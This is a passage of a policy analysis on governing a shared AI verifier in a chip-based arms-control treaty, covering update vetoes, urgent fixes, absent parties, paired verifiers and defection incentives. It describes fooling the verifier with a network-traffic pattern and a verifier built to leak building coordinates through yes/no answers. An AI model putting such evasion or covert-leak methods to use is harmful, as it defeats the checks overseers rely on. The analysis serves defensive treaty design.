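Holding an update hostage is a particular danger when expiry disables the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly bypasses the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign any update, so that only its rivals' chips stop working. They also mention the opposite view that a veto over all further AI development is desirable because everyone bears the risk.

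The draft treaty also contains a shutdown rule. If the technical body finds that current methods cannot give enough assurance, the owners have to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. But each of the two leading governments can veto the technical body's decisions, so on a plain reading, either could block a finding that would shut down its own chips.

A third party would work best on a narrow question. Finke considers a council of experts whose approval the parties would need before relaxing an AI agreement. Governments might weigh the risks differently from the council and see its power as a limit on their sovereignty. They might accept it more easily if it judged only whether someone had solved specific problems they had chosen in advance. For an AI verifier, the experts could judge whether an update had passed the tests both states had agreed on. They would still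 have to see secret test cases, which the state that expected to lose could refuse to share.

Returning to human inspectors is the most promising default, because it resembles the fallback that worked at Votkinsk in 1990. Scher and Thiergart think increased physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. But inspections are hard to scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, so if that country had 200 declared data centres, inspectors could visit only one in ten each year.

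The default after a refusal should apply only to the equipment in dispute. The old version might continue for 90 days, then lose its authority for the new chip only. Inspectors could then make monthly visits to each data centre that used the chip. A state that blocked the update to avoid scrutiny would face more of it, from human inspectors who could remember what they saw. The other state might refuse an honest update to get its inspectors into the data centres, so the hosts would need protection, such as a fixed route through the building and an end to the visits as soon as the update passed the joint tests.

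The two states could also make delaying an update less useful by keeping sealed records of the sensor readings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that an improved classifier could search old records for violations that its predecessor missed. A state that cheated while the verifier was out of date would then risk detection by every later version. This would not deter a state that expected to gain a decisive lead before the next update, or one that meant to block updates permanently.

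### Urgent fixes

Suppose engineers in State B discover that a certain pattern of network traffic makes the verifier report "no violation" whatever the chips are doing. Four and a half months is far too long to wait for a repair. But State B has to reveal the flaw to get State A to approve the repair, and State A can then exploit the flaw until the repair is in place. State A may also have found the flaw already and have good reason to block the repair. Aarne and Petrie think this second possibility could lead key states to reject an agreement in which the chips themselves enforce the rules.

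The two states could solve part of the problem by separating the power to stop the verifier from the power to change it. Either state could suspend the affected function at once, without giving details. Both states would still have to sign off on any change to the software, but duty officers could do so within 72 hours if the repair changed no verdicts on the joint test set.

Suspending the verifier must trigger other checks that are at least as strict, or a state would suspend it just before cheating. The draft treaty's rule for challenge inspections is a possible model. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another member state could watch the site and inspect vehicles leaving it.

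The draft's 30-day limit on emergency changes would need adjusting. When a security repair lapses, it reopens a vulnerability that both states now know about, whereas a lapsed emergency change to a numerical limit restores the old number and does little harm. If the commission hasn't approved an emergency repair after 30 days, the affected function should therefore be suspended and inspectors should do its work.

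Both states would sign each version cryptographically, but an attacker who broke the signature method could forge an update containing any code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends signatures that would withstand a quantum computer. The physical seals and joint installation would give some protection even if the signatures failed.

### When one side stops attending

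Russia's refusal to meet after 2021 is the hardest case for any of these rules. If both governments had to sign every change to an AI verifier, it could not be updated once either one stopped taking part.

Advance approval helps a little here, because routine updates under an existing plan need no meeting. They could continue for, say, a year, provided that both states still let technicians in. The draft treaty gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A missed deadline would show that a state is not responding, but the deadlines cannot force it to respond.

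Treating silence as consent would not work well for larger updates. START did not require a silent party to carry out an agreement's practical activities. For an AI verifier, the practical activity is loading the new version on machines in the silent party's territory, so the old version would still be running there even though the update was formally valid.

A state that stays away from the commission's meetings has not withdrawn from the agreement, so it can keep the benefits of membership while the verifier becomes outdated. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing state would give up or destroy its large chip clusters. A commission could count a long absence, perhaps six months, as notice of withdrawal. The absent government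 would then have to choose between returning and withdrawing, and the other government would know when it was free to respond.

Inspectors could take over in the meantime only if the absent state admitted them. A state with something to hide in its data centres would probably refuse, as Russia did at its missile bases. The other government would then have to rely on its own intelligence and whatever pressure it could apply.

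### Would rivals ever share control?

A sceptic could object that rivals are unlikely to agree to share an AI verifier, because Washington and Moscow shared data for decades but never their analysis, and because no serious government would let a rival veto improvements to the system that monitors that rival. Finke also warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

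This objection is strong against a single verifier that replaces each side's own judgment, but weaker if each state keeps its own satellites and analysts, as the draft treaty expects the United States and China to do. The shared verifier would then be one source among several, so a government could more easily tolerate a rival's veto over it.

The two states could also avoid most of the shared control by using two verifiers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. Each bloc would need to trust only its own processor. They say an increase in security costs from perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost would be tolerable.

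Under this approach, each state would train and update its own AI verifier, and both verifiers would read the same data. When their verdicts differed, inspectors would check in person. State B would no longer need State A's consent to make its verifier more accurate. State A would still have to check that State B's verifier did not send out secrets from State A's data centres, but that is easier than checking whether it judges well. The work of checking the neutron detectors was divided similarly, with the host confirming that they measured only neutrons and the inspectors confirming that they worked.

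Even a verifier that can answer only yes or no could leak information, because each answer carries up to one bit. Recording a building's position to within about ten metres takes roughly 43 bits, so a verifier designed to leak could hide the coordinates of about 23 buildings in a thousand answers. The host would want to limit the number of answers and rerun some of the questions on its own copy of the verifier to check whether the answers came from the agreed software.

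Whether rivals would want any of this depends on what they think would happen without an agreement. Aarne and Petrie compare staying in an AI agreement with defecting from it to race ahead. They assume that a state values winning the race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that defecting first gives it at most a 75 percent chance of winning. They conclude that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

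At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a simple version of the calculation, which counts both losing and catastrophe as zero, values defecting at 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, and staying at 1. At 20 percent, the value of defecting falls to 0.9 and staying is clearly better. Governments that thought the risk was much lower than 10 percent would have little reason to accept shared control of a verifier, even if the commission's procedure for updating it worked perfectly.
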